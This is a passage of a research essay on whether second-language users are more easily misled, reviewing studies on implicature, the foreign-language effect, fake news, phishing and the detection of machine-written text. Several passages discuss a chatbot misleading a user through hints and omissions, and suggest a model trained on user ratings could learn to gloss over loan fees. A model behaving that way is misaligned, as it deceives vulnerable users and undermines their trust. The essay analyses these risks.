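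In the first experiment, 120 native Mandarin speakers listened to lists of related words, some in Mandarin and some in English. A list might include "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep", and people often remember hearing the missing word. Participants recalled each list and also reported any word that came to mind but that they thought had not been on it. This let the researchers separate people who never thought of "sleep" from people who thought of it and rejected it. Participants were better at rejecting the missing words in English than in Mandarin. A second experiment tested whether misleading information about an event would alter participants' memories of it, as one witness's mistaken account can alter another's. The misleading information produced no false memories when participants received it in their foreign language.

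The word-list results suggest that people checked more carefully in a foreign language, since they rejected the missing word even though it had come to mind. They may also have taken in less of the misleading account. Both experiments varied the language in which the same kind of person received the information, so they are more relevant to chatbot users than most lie-detection research. Their results count against the assumption that anyone working in a second language is easier to mislead.

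The benefit may depend on knowing the language well enough to have attention left for checking what is said. The Mandarin speakers in the first experiment had started learning English at age nine, on average, and rated their English at 5.2 out of 7. Someone at an intermediate (B1) level whose rent is due may have little attention left after working out what each sentence means. If the extra mental load does make some people easier to mislead, they are probably more like this person than like the participants in either study.

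## Understanding hints, irony and commitment in a second language

Liars in lie-detection experiments state their false claims outright. The loan answer misleads through implicature, emphasis and omission, so someone who is excellent at detecting lies could still come away with a false belief. To avoid being misled, the man who is short of rent has to notice that the answer makes the loan sound cheap, and then ask whether it is. Noticing the suggestion takes pragmatic competence, in which first-language users have a clear advantage that they don't have in lie detection.

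### Three ways to read one sentence

Even when they know the language, listeners have to infer part of what a speaker means. In *Understanding verbal understanding*, Sperber (1994) gives the example "It's late", which can mean that it is time to go home when said at a party, or that the train is behind schedule when said on a railway platform. Sperber describes three strategies listeners use to work out which meaning is intended.

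Naive optimists assume that the speaker is benevolent and competent, so they settle on the first interpretation that comes to mind and seems worth knowing. Cautious optimists also assume benevolence, but they allow that the speaker may have misjudged the audience, so they look for an interpretation the speaker might have *thought* would be obvious and useful to them. Listeners who use the third strategy, sophisticated understanding, assume only that the speaker wants to *seem* benevolent and competent. They work out what the speaker wants them to believe and decide separately whether to believe it.

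Sperber illustrates the third strategy with a couple at a party. Carol is bored and says "It's late" at 11:30, hoping John will think that their babysitter has to leave at midnight. John happens to know that Carol has asked the sitter to stay until one. If he took her good will for granted, he would decide that she meant something else, because a benevolent speaker wouldn't want him to believe something she knows is false. He can recognise the trick only if he stops assuming that she is benevolent.

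Suppose someone with sore knees asks a chatbot about a supplement, and it replies, "Some studies support this supplement." That would be true even if two small studies had found a benefit and ten larger ones had found none. Mentioning studies hints that the supplement works, but saying "some" instead of "most" hints that the evidence is mixed.

A naive optimist deciding whether to buy the supplement accepts the easiest useful interpretation, which is that the science supports the supplement. A cautious optimist might wonder why a helpful writer chose "some" and conclude that it was a warning. This reader notices the hedge but still trusts the answer to give a fair picture, and so has no reason to suspect ten negative studies. A reader using sophisticated understanding sees that the sentence would leave many people thinking the supplement works, and that someone selling it might choose exactly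 those words, so this reader asks how many studies found no benefit. If a chatbot has no intentions to suspect, the reader can still suspect the company that wrote its instructions.

Someone reading in a second language might miss that "some" suggests "not all", or might settle for the first interpretation more often. In Sperber's account, listeners follow the path of least effort, and looking for a second meaning takes more effort when every sentence is harder to read. This is only a prediction, and there is reason to doubt it, because the Mandarin speakers rejected more false memories in English than in Mandarin.

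### Understanding a claim and believing it

Even someone who reads a text naively does not have to believe it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people constantly check how competent and honest a speaker is, and whether the content makes sense. They treat these checks, which they call epistemic vigilance, as separate from understanding.

Understanding does require some trust, but only provisional trust. In one of their examples, Andy hears that Joan is to bring champagne to a dinner and objects that champagne is expensive. Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy has always taken Joan for an underpaid junior academic. If he insisted on an interpretation that fitted this belief, he would take Barbara to mean that Joan has *some* money, which is hardly worth saying. To see that Barbara means Joan can easily afford champagne, he has to read the remark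 as if he were going to change his mind about Joan, though he can then decide not to.

This account differs from truth-default theory, in which listeners believe what they hear until something triggers suspicion. Sperber and colleagues object that listeners who weren't already monitoring could never notice the trigger. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but also keep a low-level watch on where everyone is going.

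They also question a well-known series of experiments that seemed to show that people automatically believe what they read. Participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the researchers distracted them during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

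If people are more vigilant when the stakes are higher, a man whose rent is due has good reason to be vigilant, but he can only check what he notices. He might check whether the lender really approves people the same day, because the answer mentions it, but not how high the fees are, because he doesn't realise that the phrase "some fees" has given him an idea of their size.

The linguist Manuel Padilla Cruz has applied this theory to language learners. Padilla Cruz (2012), *Epistemic vigilance, cautious optimism and sophisticated understanding*, treats naive optimism as the listener's default strategy. Vigilance makes listeners switch to a more demanding one when they notice a speaker's slip, a mistake of their own or an attempt to mislead them. Learners make more mistakes as listeners. They may not know a word or a convention, and may arrive at a meaning that makes sense but that nobody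 intended. Padilla Cruz (2013), *Metapsychological awareness of comprehension and epistemic vigilance of L2 communication*, argues that learners who trust such a meaning can misjudge what the speaker believes and wants. They therefore need to be vigilant about their own understanding as well as about the speaker.

Padilla Cruz (2016), in *Vigilance mechanisms in interpretation*, suggests that the same mental mechanisms for vigilance operate in every language a person uses, though they may need time to adjust to a new one. On this view, a Polish reader who sees through advertisements in Polish does not become gullible in English, but may lack the kind of detail that prompts suspicion.

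### How many hints learners miss

In 1988 the linguist Lawrence Bouton used 33 short English dialogues to test 436 international students entering an American university. In one, David says that his date has cancelled and he has a spare theatre ticket. Mark, whose sister is visiting that weekend, asks whether David has met her. The student has to pick out Mark's meaning, that David should take her.

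In *Factors influencing the comprehension of conversational implicatures by native and non-native speakers*, Kavetska (2021) repeated the test online with 17 dialogues, 12 of them Bouton's. The participants were volunteers who rated their own English.

| Level of English | Expected answers, 1988 | Expected answers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| B2 (upper intermediate) | 63% | 73% |
| C1 (advanced) | not tested | 78% |
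| C2 (near-native) | not tested | 80% |
| Native speakers | 86% | 85% |

Everyone read the same English dialogues, so the speaker's language never varied. Bouton's students differed in first language and country but had similar proficiency, while Kavetska's volunteers also differed in proficiency. In her results, the gap between second-language and native speakers falls from 12 points at B2 to 7 at C1 and 5 at C2. She considers it negligible from C1 upwards, which seems generous.

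The figures are approximate. The paper gives the number of non-native volunteers as 139 in one place, but its counts by level add up to 157. Its B2 group also scored ten points higher than Bouton's students at the same nominal level, perhaps because many of the volunteers had already lived in an English-speaking country. In a larger experiment, reported in *Comprehending implied meaning in English as a foreign language*, 160 Japanese students at different levels and 46 native speakers listened to dialogues and answered 38 questions. That experiment also found that proficiency made a reliable difference to the students' accuracy. It measured response times too, but speed should matter less to someone who can reread a chatbot's reply.

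Bouton's test design probably exaggerates the gap between Americans and learners. He first asked both groups to explain the dialogues in their own words. He then used the Americans' most common explanation as the right answer and the learners' most common other explanations as the wrong ones, so the wrong answers were ones likely to appeal to learners. The scores measure agreement with Americans, which is still useful if a chatbot uses language largely as Americans do.

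Scores differed more between language groups than between proficiency levels. In the 2021 test, German speakers gave 86% of the expected answers, slightly more than native English speakers, while speakers of Hindi, Urdu, Tamil and other South Asian languages gave 59%. The South Asian group had only about 20 people, and the groups may also have differed in proficiency. According to *Pragmatic awareness of conversational implicatures*, Bouton attributed such differences to culture rather than proficiency. But his students were all at about the same level, so his study could hardly have detected an effect of proficiency.

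Culture could plausibly matter, because hints depend on what people normally say. Kavetska describes research from Madagascar by Keenan (1976), which influenced Bouton. A Malagasy speaker who knows exactly where his mother is may answer that she is either at home or at the market. A Western listener infers that he doesn't know which, but a Malagasy listener doesn't, because people there don't expect to hear everything the speaker knows.

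Living where the language is spoken seems to help, but slowly. Indiana University's *Implicature* summarises Bouton's comparison of advanced learners who had lived in the United States for 17 months, 33 months, or between four and seven years. The first two groups averaged 18.06 and 18.80 points, not a reliable difference, and Bouton concluded that most of the progress had come in the first 17 months. Each group was made up of different people, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But Bouton (1994), in *Conversational implicature in a second language*, followed the same students over time and also found that they learned rather slowly without teaching. Some gap may remain even among highly proficient learners, since native speakers did significantly better than they did in a 2013 test by Roever, also described by Indiana University.

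### Faint praise and irony

In what researchers call understated criticism, a speaker praises something unimportant instead of finding fault. It is the hint most like a chatbot's mild warning, and among the hardest to understand. In Kavetska's hardest item, Mr Ranger asks what Mr Ryan thought of a student's term paper, and Mr Ryan says, "I thought it was well typed." Only 46% of native speakers and about a third of non-native speakers chose the expected answer, that he didn't like it.

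In Bouton's original study, learners gave the expected answer to such items 53% of the time and Americans just over 75%. In 2021 the two groups were almost level at about 60%, mainly because the native speakers did worse. *English Language Learners' Comprehension and Production of Implicatures* (Rızaoğlu and Yavuz, 2017) tested 90 upper-intermediate Turkish students. They did fairly well overall but had considerable difficulty with understated criticism.

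Kavetska suspects that these items require knowledge of academic life, since a reader has to know that typing is not what makes a term paper good. If so, a reader of the loan answer similarly has to know that fees are the main thing to worry about before a mention as brief as "some fees can apply" can seem suspicious.

Second-language users show no such general difficulty with irony. In Kavetska's study, German speakers gave the expected answer to 87% of the ironic items, speakers of Slavic and Romance languages to about 80%, and native English speakers to 76%. The South Asian group did so for 52%. Most of the second-language volunteers rated their English as advanced, so these scores are weak evidence of how well B1 learners understand irony.

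### "Some", "may" and other small words

Other research examines how people infer "not all" from "some". Participants judge sentences such as "Some roses are flowers", which is literally true but misleading because all roses are flowers. Those who reject the sentence have inferred "not all", while those who accept it have kept to the literal meaning.

*Pragmatic competence and pragmatic tolerance in foreign language acquisition* sets out two predictions about how often second-language users take "some" to mean "some but not all". Both assume that these users have less mental capacity to spare. If the inference is automatic and setting it aside takes effort, they should draw it more often than native speakers. If drawing it takes effort, they should draw it less often. Results have been inconsistent, and some experiments found that learners drew the inference more often.

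Hedges work similarly. A writer who could have written "this treatment works" but wrote "this treatment may work" suggests that the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim. The research on "some" therefore gives no firm reason to expect second-language readers to overlook hedges in general. But that research is an imperfect guide, because participants judged one short sentence at a time, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer could miss "may" in a paragraph about money. Readers who notice "may" could still take it to express more or less certainty than the writer meant, because languages differ in how they word certainty.

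None of the dialogue tests asked learners how sure a speaker was. *Relevance theory, epistemic vigilance and pragmatic competence* comes closer, because it tested learners on newspaper editorials, in which readers have to judge how far to accept a writer's argument. It compared groups of learners with and without special teaching, and concluded that vigilance is a key part of becoming pragmatically competent. But understanding an editorial involves much more than noticing hedges, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about how learners handle hedges.

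### When missing a hint protects the reader

Contrary to what the argument so far assumes, people who miss hints are sometimes harder to mislead, because a misleading hint does no harm to a reader who misses it. Someone who takes "Some studies support this supplement" to mean only that such studies exist has learned nothing false. The same reader might take the loan answer's remark about "many people in your position" as a fact about other people rather than as advice. Appeals to guilt or status that depend on innuendo should also affect this reader less.

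The danger is that readers miss hints that would have warned them. A reader who overlooks the "may" in "A lender may be able to approve you today" could promise the money to a landlord. A reader who misses irony can mistake criticism for a recommendation, for instance if they ask about a lender and the chatbot quotes a customer who wrote "Wonderful company, if you enjoy paying for everything twice."

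Missing a change of topic is risky too. Suppose the man asks whether a lender is safe and is told only how quickly the money arrives. The philosopher Paul Grice, whose theory *Implicature Comprehension in L2* explains, pointed out that people can signal that a subject is unwelcome by abruptly changing it, for example to the weather. A first-language user may recognise the evasion and ask again. Kavetska mentions a suggestion by Zufferey and colleagues that less proficient users who can't see the point of a remark blame their own English and stop looking for the point. If so, an evasive answer would make the man doubt his English rather than the lender.

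Which kind of failure matters more depends on what people believe after missing a hint, and the term-paper item gives some evidence of this. Only about one in eight of the non-native speakers chose the literal answer, that Mr Ryan thought the paper was certainly well typed. According to the percentages Kavetska reports, slightly more than half concluded that he thought it was a good paper. So most of those who missed the criticism inferred an opinion beyond the literal meaning, and it was the opposite of the one he meant to convey.

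That result comes from one item about one term paper, with no option for "can't tell", and many native speakers made the same mistake. But it fits Sperber's account of naive optimism. For someone hoping to solve a problem, the easiest useful interpretation of an answer is usually that the suggested solution is good. Understanding a faint warning requires going past that interpretation to a less welcome one. If this is right, second-language users will tend to understand the sales pitch but miss the warning, which would leave them worse off on balance.

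The implicature experiments can't confirm that, because researchers asked participants what a speaker meant, not whether they believed it or would act on it. In a direct test, researchers would show the loan answer to readers at several levels of English, then ask them what they think the loan costs and whether they would apply for it.

Other users may also be harmed. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that listeners' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. The same could be true of a chatbot trained on users' ratings. Users who don't notice that an answer glossed over the fees won't rate it lower for that, and the model could learn to gloss over fees with everyone.

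### Teaching learners to be vigilant

Padilla Cruz wants language teachers to train vigilance, but there is little evidence about whether that would protect anyone. He supports the idea with a small qualitative study in which learners of Spanish and English accepted wrong interpretations in listening tasks because, in his view, they weren't vigilant enough. He leaves open whether instruction could help.

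There is better reason to think that teachers can help learners understand hints. *Pragmatic awareness of conversational implicatures* calls explicit teaching promising and cites two studies of implicature that support it. Researchers have since tried more specific lessons. In *Teaching Conversational Implicature*, Sagdic and Hirschi compared two ways of teaching indirect criticism to high-intermediate learners in the United States. In *The Effectiveness of Consciousness-Raising Approach in Interpreting Conversational Implicature Using Audiovisual Input*, Alsalloom used 12 clips from the sitcom *Friends* in a study of 126 Saudi students, on hints including irony and indirect criticism.

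These studies are about interpreting hints, not resisting them. A lesson that taught the man to hear "many people in your position" as a recommendation could make the sales pitch more effective, unless it also gave him a reason to distrust the pitch. The training that Padilla Cruz proposes has a related limitation. He hopes it will move learners from naive to cautious optimism, but cautious optimists still assume that the writer means well. They are better at recognizing the warning when an honest writer says "some", but they would not go looking for the ten studies that found nothing.

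Rewording the answer would require less of the learner than either kind of lesson. "Two small studies found a benefit, and ten larger studies found none" uses simple words and leaves hardly anything to infer. It would also help the native speakers who thought Mr Ryan liked the paper.

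## Judging headlines and fraudulent emails in a foreign language

The implicature tests measured what people thought a speaker meant, whereas studies of news headlines and phishing emails measure what people believe and do. Phishing emails are fraudulent messages that pose as coming from a trusted sender to get people to click a link or give away personal details. Judging headlines and emails is also the closest human parallel to reading a chatbot's answer, because the reader has only text to go on. Researchers usually call the language in these studies a "foreign language", meaning one learned after the first, often at school.

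### Thinking in a foreign language

Some psychologists believe that people think more clearly in a foreign language. In 2012, Keysar, Hayakawa and An asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. People usually prefer the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the preference weakens or disappears when the same outcomes are described as deaths. The wording made much less difference to people reading in a foreign language. Researchers have since reported other changes in judgment, which they call the foreign-language effect.

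The usual explanation is emotional distance. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a research overview, describes evidence that words such as "death" and "cancer" produce weaker skin responses in a language people learned formally after the age of seven. If emotion drives a bias, weakening the emotion should weaken the bias. By the same reasoning, it should be harder for a chatbot to frighten or flatter users in their second language.

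But emotional distance can also weaken a warning. In experiments described in the overview, Italians judged hazards such as nuclear power less risky when they read about them in English, and Chinese speakers judged the side effects of medical treatments less negatively in English. The man who is short of rent might find "some fees can apply" even less alarming in English than in his own language.

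The opposing account is that reading in a foreign language takes mental effort, which leaves less for reasoning. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* (Dias Costa, 2026) defends a version of this for moral choices. In a foreign language, people are more willing to say they would push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others, which some researchers took as a sign of less emotional reasoning. Dias Costa cites analyses that measure concern for rules and concern for consequences separately and find that both fall in a foreign language, so people aren't weighing the consequences more carefully. According to a meta-analysis described in *Beyond Trolleyology*, the shift is also very small and appears only in dilemmas that involve direct contact with the victim.

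Białek (2023), in *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect*, finds inconsistent support for the idea that people decide better in a foreign language because they feel less or reflect more. If they reflected more, they should do better on trick questions, but they do not. In one such question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five.

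Białek and colleagues also asked people whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. People are more likely to accept an argument when its conclusion is believable, even if the logic is bad. Participants tended to feel less confident when belief and logic conflicted, a useful sign that they might be wrong. In a foreign language, this drop in confidence was smaller, and they reasoned less accurately.

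In the first experiment of *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026), people using a foreign language took longer over moral dilemmas, felt less sure of their answers and changed them more often. In a second experiment, the effects depended on proficiency and on the set of dilemmas. These results are compatible with the previous finding, which they seem at first to contradict, because a person can feel less sure of every answer and still be worse at knowing which answers to doubt.

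Hu and colleagues also list errors that other researchers found more common in a foreign language. One is the Moses illusion, in which people answer the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. A chatbot's answer can also contain a false assumption. For example, an answer that compares three lenders assumes that borrowing is the right solution.

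### News in two languages

Muda, Pennycook and colleagues (2023), in *People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language*, tested the opening premise more directly than any of the lie-detection studies did. They ran two preregistered experiments with a total of 570 proficient bilinguals. Each participant judged true and false news in both a native and a foreign language. The first experiment used international news, and the second used more local news.

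In both experiments, participants were worse at telling true news from false in their foreign language, and they found false headlines more believable in that language. They found true headlines less believable in the foreign language in the first experiment and equally believable in both languages in the second.

A change in general trust can't explain the results of the first experiment. If the participants had become more trusting in the foreign language, they would have believed more of the true headlines too, and if they had become more suspicious, they would have believed fewer of the false ones. The second experiment is less clear-cut, because participants believed false headlines more and true ones no differently, which could partly reflect a small increase in trust. But Muda and colleagues modelled the judgments and attributed the loss to poorer discrimination, not to a different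 strategy for answering. Using a foreign language made people more like reader C in the earlier table, who can't tell true from false well, than like reader B, who is merely trusting.

The results also count against the emotional account, because in the first experiment the loss did not depend on how arousing participants found the news. In both experiments, the loss also did not depend on how inclined participants were to reflect, so urging second-language users to think harder may not help them much.

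Each person served as their own comparison, so differences in education or country can't explain the loss. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a foreign language can make even people who know it well worse at telling real from fake. The premise, though, is about how second-language users compare with first-language users, and the experiments don't show that. A careful Polish reader might judge English headlines less well than Polish ones and still judge them better than the average Briton does. The experiments also didn't include intermediate speakers, who should show a larger loss if mental effort is the cause.

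There is contrary evidence on false stories. Fernández-López and Perea (2020), in *Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does*, gave university students fake news stories in their native language or a foreign one to test whether the foreign language would make the stories less credible, as the emotional account suggests. In both experiments, their Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that language made no difference. Bayesian methods can support the absence of an effect instead of merely failing to find one. In the second experiment, stories with more negative emotion were more credible, whatever the language.

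This conflicts with Muda and colleagues' finding that false headlines are more believable in a foreign language, possibly because a story gives readers more to evaluate than a headline does. But discrimination also depends on how many true stories readers believe, and students who believed the same number of false stories in both languages could still have differed in that. Muda and colleagues measured belief in both true and false headlines, so their study is better evidence on whether a foreign language makes readers worse judges.

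### Language as a sign of who is speaking

Readers may also trust or distrust a text because of what its language suggests about the writer. Erlich, Aslett and colleagues (2025), in *How Language Shapes Belief in Misinformation*, studied this in Ukraine over ten weeks in 2024, during the war with Russia. They recruited 1,116 adults who preferred Ukrainian and 781 who preferred Russian. Each respondent read five recent articles, each in a randomly chosen language, and rated their accuracy on a four-point scale. Professional fact-checkers judged 37 of the 50 articles true and ten false or misleading, and couldn't classify the other three.

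Respondents who preferred Ukrainian rated false stories 0.18 points lower when they read them in Russian, but they also believed true stories less. They were warier of Russian-language news but no better at telling true stories from false ones. Respondents who preferred Russian rated false stories 0.15 points higher in Ukrainian, though this result was less robust. Some may have come to associate Ukrainian with accurate reporting.

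Nearly all Ukrainians report high proficiency in both languages, so limited understanding is an unlikely explanation. For the same reason, the study offers little evidence about second-language users who struggle with a text. It does show that a change of language can raise trust in some groups and lower it in others. The overview of the foreign-language effect reports that Chinese speakers in Hong Kong trusted information about COVID-19 vaccines more when it was in English. Someone who regards English as the language of science or good government might trust a chatbot more in English for reasons unrelated to proficiency.

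Erlich and colleagues also tested a remedy by showing half of their respondents Facebook's tips for spotting false news. In earlier research, the tips had helped people in the United States and India tell true stories from false ones. In Ukraine, the tips lowered ratings of false stories by 0.12 points but lowered ratings of true stories by about as much, so people were no better at telling them apart. One possible reason is that Ukrainians had little left to learn from general tips after years of exposure to propaganda and lessons in media literacy.

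A general warning could therefore do second-language users as much harm as good, especially if they resemble reader C. *Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a meta-analysis of news judgments, concludes that there is more room to improve people's ability to tell true news from false by getting them to accept true news than by getting them to reject false news. A chatbot that told the man to distrust what he reads about loans might make him doubt the lender's terms, or honest advice about cheaper credit.

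### Avoiding fraud by ignoring email

Phishing studies seem to conflict on whether second-language users are in more danger. Earlier research suggested that they are. In *Why They Ignore English Emails*, Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2021) surveyed 862 non-native English speakers (284 Germans, 276 South Koreans and 302 Japanese). In a role-play task, participants considered how they would handle emails in English and in their own language. They were more likely to ignore the English ones without inspecting them carefully, especially if they lacked confidence in their English. The Germans and South Koreans generally followed instructions in native-language emails, also without careful inspection.

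Ignoring a fraudulent email protects people even if they can't tell that it's fraudulent. Someone who deletes every English email will avoid every English email scam but also miss a genuine notice from the bank. The survey is therefore better evidence of people's caution than of their ability to detect fraud.

Participants' accounts of their difficulties suggest that their ability was weaker too. *Experiences, Behavioral Tendencies, and Concerns of Non-Native English Speakers* (Hasegawa, Yamashita and colleagues, 2022) lists five concerns. Participants had trouble understanding the content, spotting errors and unnatural wording, and finding reports of similar emails. They were also unfamiliar with English phishing and paid less attention to English emails. Difficulty spotting errors should matter less with a chatbot, whose grammar and spelling are usually good, because first-language users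 can't rely on mistakes as a clue either.

In *Linguistic Protection from Phishing*, a 2025 survey, Thomsen, Salemy and colleagues showed 400 residents of the United States simulated phishing emails along with legitimate and ambiguous ones. All the participants were fluent in English, and 100 each were native speakers of English, Mandarin, Korean and Spanish. Those who spoke English as a second language were less likely to fall for phishing than the native English speakers.

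This is evidence against the opening premise for fluent users, because it compares first- and second-language users, which Muda and colleagues' experiments don't. Both results could be true. A Korean speaker who is fluent in English might be worse at judging English text than Korean text, but more careful with English email than an American who has never had to think about it. The lower risk could come from suspicion as well as skill, and we can't tell which without knowing how often each group rejected the legitimate emails. People who move to another country may also differ from those born there in education or experience of fraud.

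### Refugees, immigrant students and American students

Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (*Linguistic Hooks*, 2026) sent simulated phishing emails to people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The emails were in English and appeared to come from Wichita State University in Kansas. The participants were 19 African refugees who had recently settled in the United States, 142 African students at the university, and 184 US-born students who spoke only English. Each refugee received 12 emails over two weeks, and each student received four over a month.

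| Group | Emails delivered | Emails opened | Links clicked | Personal details disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African refugees | 228 | 73 | 4 | 0 |
| African students | 568 | 145 | 36 | 15 |
| US-born students | 736 | 406 | 68 | 25 |

The refugees never disclosed personal details, but this doesn't show that limited English protected them, because they had several other reasons not to respond. The researchers had recruited them from a group of 48 who attended workshops on digital skills, of whom 44% said they spoke no English and most said they couldn't read it well. Many were new to email, and some lost access to the accounts the university had set up. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that an attack in the refugees' own language might have been more dangerous. During the workshops, many willingly handed over their refugee travel documents, although the researchers had told them to keep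 private records confidential.

Comparing the two groups of students is more informative. The African students disclosed details in response to 2.6% of all emails delivered and the US-born students in response to 3.4%, which was not a reliable difference. Among opened emails, the rates were about 10% for the African students and about 6% for the US-born students. The same data can make second-language users look slightly safer or slightly more at risk, depending on which emails are counted.

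Neither figure isolates the effect of language. With so few disclosures, the difference for opened emails could be chance, and the African students may have opened only the emails that already seemed relevant or convincing. But the figure for opened emails is closer to a chatbot user's situation, because the man who needs rent money has asked a question and will read the answer. Second-language users would lose much of the protection they get from ignoring unsolicited English email when they use a chatbot.

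First-language users did not do well at spotting obvious signs of fraud either. The researchers designed half of the emails to look mildly suspicious and the other half to look definitely suspicious, with dubious links or open demands for sensitive data. The US-born students made 24 of their 25 disclosures in response to the definitely suspicious emails. This must be partly because those emails asked for data more openly, but the students still complied despite being native English speakers.

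Differences in digital literacy and where participants lived also help explain why the phishing studies disagree. The students used email daily, while many of the refugees were still learning to use it. Someone living in Japan can ignore most English emails without missing much, but an immigrant in Kansas may get genuine ones from a bank, a landlord and an employer. Thomsen and colleagues studied people who were fluent and already living in the United States, so their results may not apply to a newcomer with intermediate English.

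Menon and colleagues sent only fraudulent emails, so their study can't measure how well students tell fraudulent emails from genuine ones. A student who clicked on nothing might have been good at recognising fraud or might have stopped reading university email altogether. A better test of the premise would be to send genuine and fraudulent messages to people with similar digital skills and length of residence but different levels of English.

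### When the first language is more persuasive

If people judge text less well in a foreign language, a chatbot could help by answering in their first language, but a familiar language can also make a deceptive message more persuasive. *Language as Lure* (Spero, Seow and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a large field experiment run with the government of a Melanesian country. Each month for four months, 2,000 government employees who knew both English and the local language received a simulated phishing email in one of the two languages.

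The University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* (2025) reports that emails making personal requests for help drew more clicks in the local language than in English. More than 30% of recipients clicked the link in a local-language request to review a church document, over twice the rate for the English version. Many participants said they trusted email in their own language more because they assumed scammers wouldn't use it. The other messages included a delivery notice and an airline offer, but the researchers report the effect of language only for the personal requests.

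These employees were easier to mislead in the local language, whereas Muda and colleagues' participants found false headlines more believable in the foreign one. The results probably differ because a request in the local language appears to come from a member of one's own community, while a headline usually reads as a news organisation's report in either language. But the second-language speakers in Thomsen and colleagues' survey were wary of emails in their native languages, which are less common in the United States.

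A chatbot's answer about loans is partly like a news report, because it contains factual claims, and partly like a personal request, because it addresses the reader's own problem. Translating the answer into the man's first language would probably help him notice that the fees are missing. But it could also make the recommendation sound like advice from someone he can trust, so the translation would need to state the loan's cost.

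## Deception by AI models and who notices it

The second premise of the case for adapting is that second-language users are worse at recognising deception by machines as well as by people. A disadvantage with people may not carry over to machines, because chatbots give only some of the cues that people do. If second-language users mostly miss cues that machine text never contains, they should recognise deception in that text as well as first-language users do.

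### Which cues are left

A chatbot's written answer has no accent, averted eyes or pause before an awkward question. It rarely has the misspellings and odd phrases that give away a crude scam. The liars in Dando and colleagues' café experiment gave few details, but a chatbot's answer can have plenty because a model can easily invent a chatty waiter or a wobbly table. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, found that people did no better than chance at spotting invented life stories after a language model rewrote them to match what people expect of true stories.

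The remaining cues are in the content. If the loan answer said at the start that the lender runs no credit checks and at the end that the rate depends on the borrower's credit history, a reader could catch the contradiction without knowing anything about loans. Catching an implausible claim, such as that nobody pays more than five dollars in fees, takes some knowledge of what loans cost. A missing price or source is even harder to notice, because the reader has to expect it first. Pressure, such as "approval closes at midnight", should make readers wonder why a neutral adviser would hurry them.

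Users seem to rely on content to spot false answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Of these, 58% said poor content was the main sign, and a few mentioned intuition or common sense. But people can only describe the false answers they noticed, and the ones they missed may have looked quite different.

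### The levelling argument

Fluent machine text might remove the advantage that first-language readers have over second-language readers in noticing deception. A native English speaker would immediately delete a scam email that begins "Dear costumer, kindly to verify you account", while someone with B1 English may see nothing wrong. If the scammer has a language model rewrite the email to begin "We noticed an unusual sign-in", grammar no longer helps either reader, and there is less need for a safeguard meant to make up for the first-language reader's advantage.

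There is some evidence that polished writing hides mistakes. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. First-language readers may also never have gained much from surface cues. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that wording commonly associated with deception did not help identify lies embedded in otherwise accurate text. Either way, second-language readers lose little by missing stylistic cues in a polished answer.

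The argument is much weaker for cues in the content, because noticing them depends on comprehension. To catch the contradiction about credit checks, a reader must understand both sentences and remember the first when reading the second. Someone with B1 English may understand each sentence but miss the contradiction because reading takes so much effort. Fluent text could even widen the gap between the two readers, since it leaves them only the content to go on, and the first-language reader understands that better.

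Second-language readers are also no safer when AI polish removes the clumsy wording that used to alert native speakers. Someone who believed the clumsy email will believe the polished one too, and now the native speaker may believe it as well. So even if AI does put all readers in the same position, that supports a universal default that protects everyone, rather than having no safeguards. Users also don't all get equally good text. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) report in *Lost in Translation* that models give lower-quality answers to less fluent English prompts.

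### Telling machine writing from human writing

*You Had Better Check the Facts* (Dankova, 2023) is the most direct comparison of first- and second-language readers of machine text, but it is now dated. It tested people on text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that Dankova had trained further on medical news. Each reader saw three paragraphs by the model and three from a medical news website, plus an obvious fake as an attention check, and had to say which ones a machine had written. All the texts were in English, and the readers differed in first language and self-rated proficiency.

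| Readers | Machine texts identified | Human texts identified |
|---|---|---|
| 88 first-language | 79% | 80% |
| 40 advanced second-language (C1–C2) | 77% | 71% |

Dankova concludes that first- and second-language readers were equally able to defend themselves against machine-written fake news, and that the second-language readers were more sceptical, since they more often judged human texts to be machine-written. But they also caught slightly fewer machine texts, and if they had only been more suspicious, they would have caught more. With machine texts as the target, the percentages give a d′ of about 1.6 for first-language readers and 1.3 for second-language readers. This suggests that the second-language readers were somewhat worse at telling the texts apart, as well as a little more suspicious. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for overall accuracy but not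 for Dankova's preferred score, which gives more weight to catching machine texts.

The study provides little evidence about the users most likely to need help, because only five readers had intermediate English (B1–B2). Their scores differed significantly from those of both other groups, which Dankova treats as a hint that proficiency matters, but five people are far too few to establish that.

The study's findings on cues are less dated. For first-language readers, internal contradictions were the best sign of machine writing, followed by factual errors, and both were more useful than bad grammar. The sample of second-language readers was too small for the same statistical analysis, but contradictions and factual errors were the most reliable signs for them too. So even when models wrote badly, content was a better guide than grammar. Models now contradict themselves less often, so readers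 have this cue less often too.

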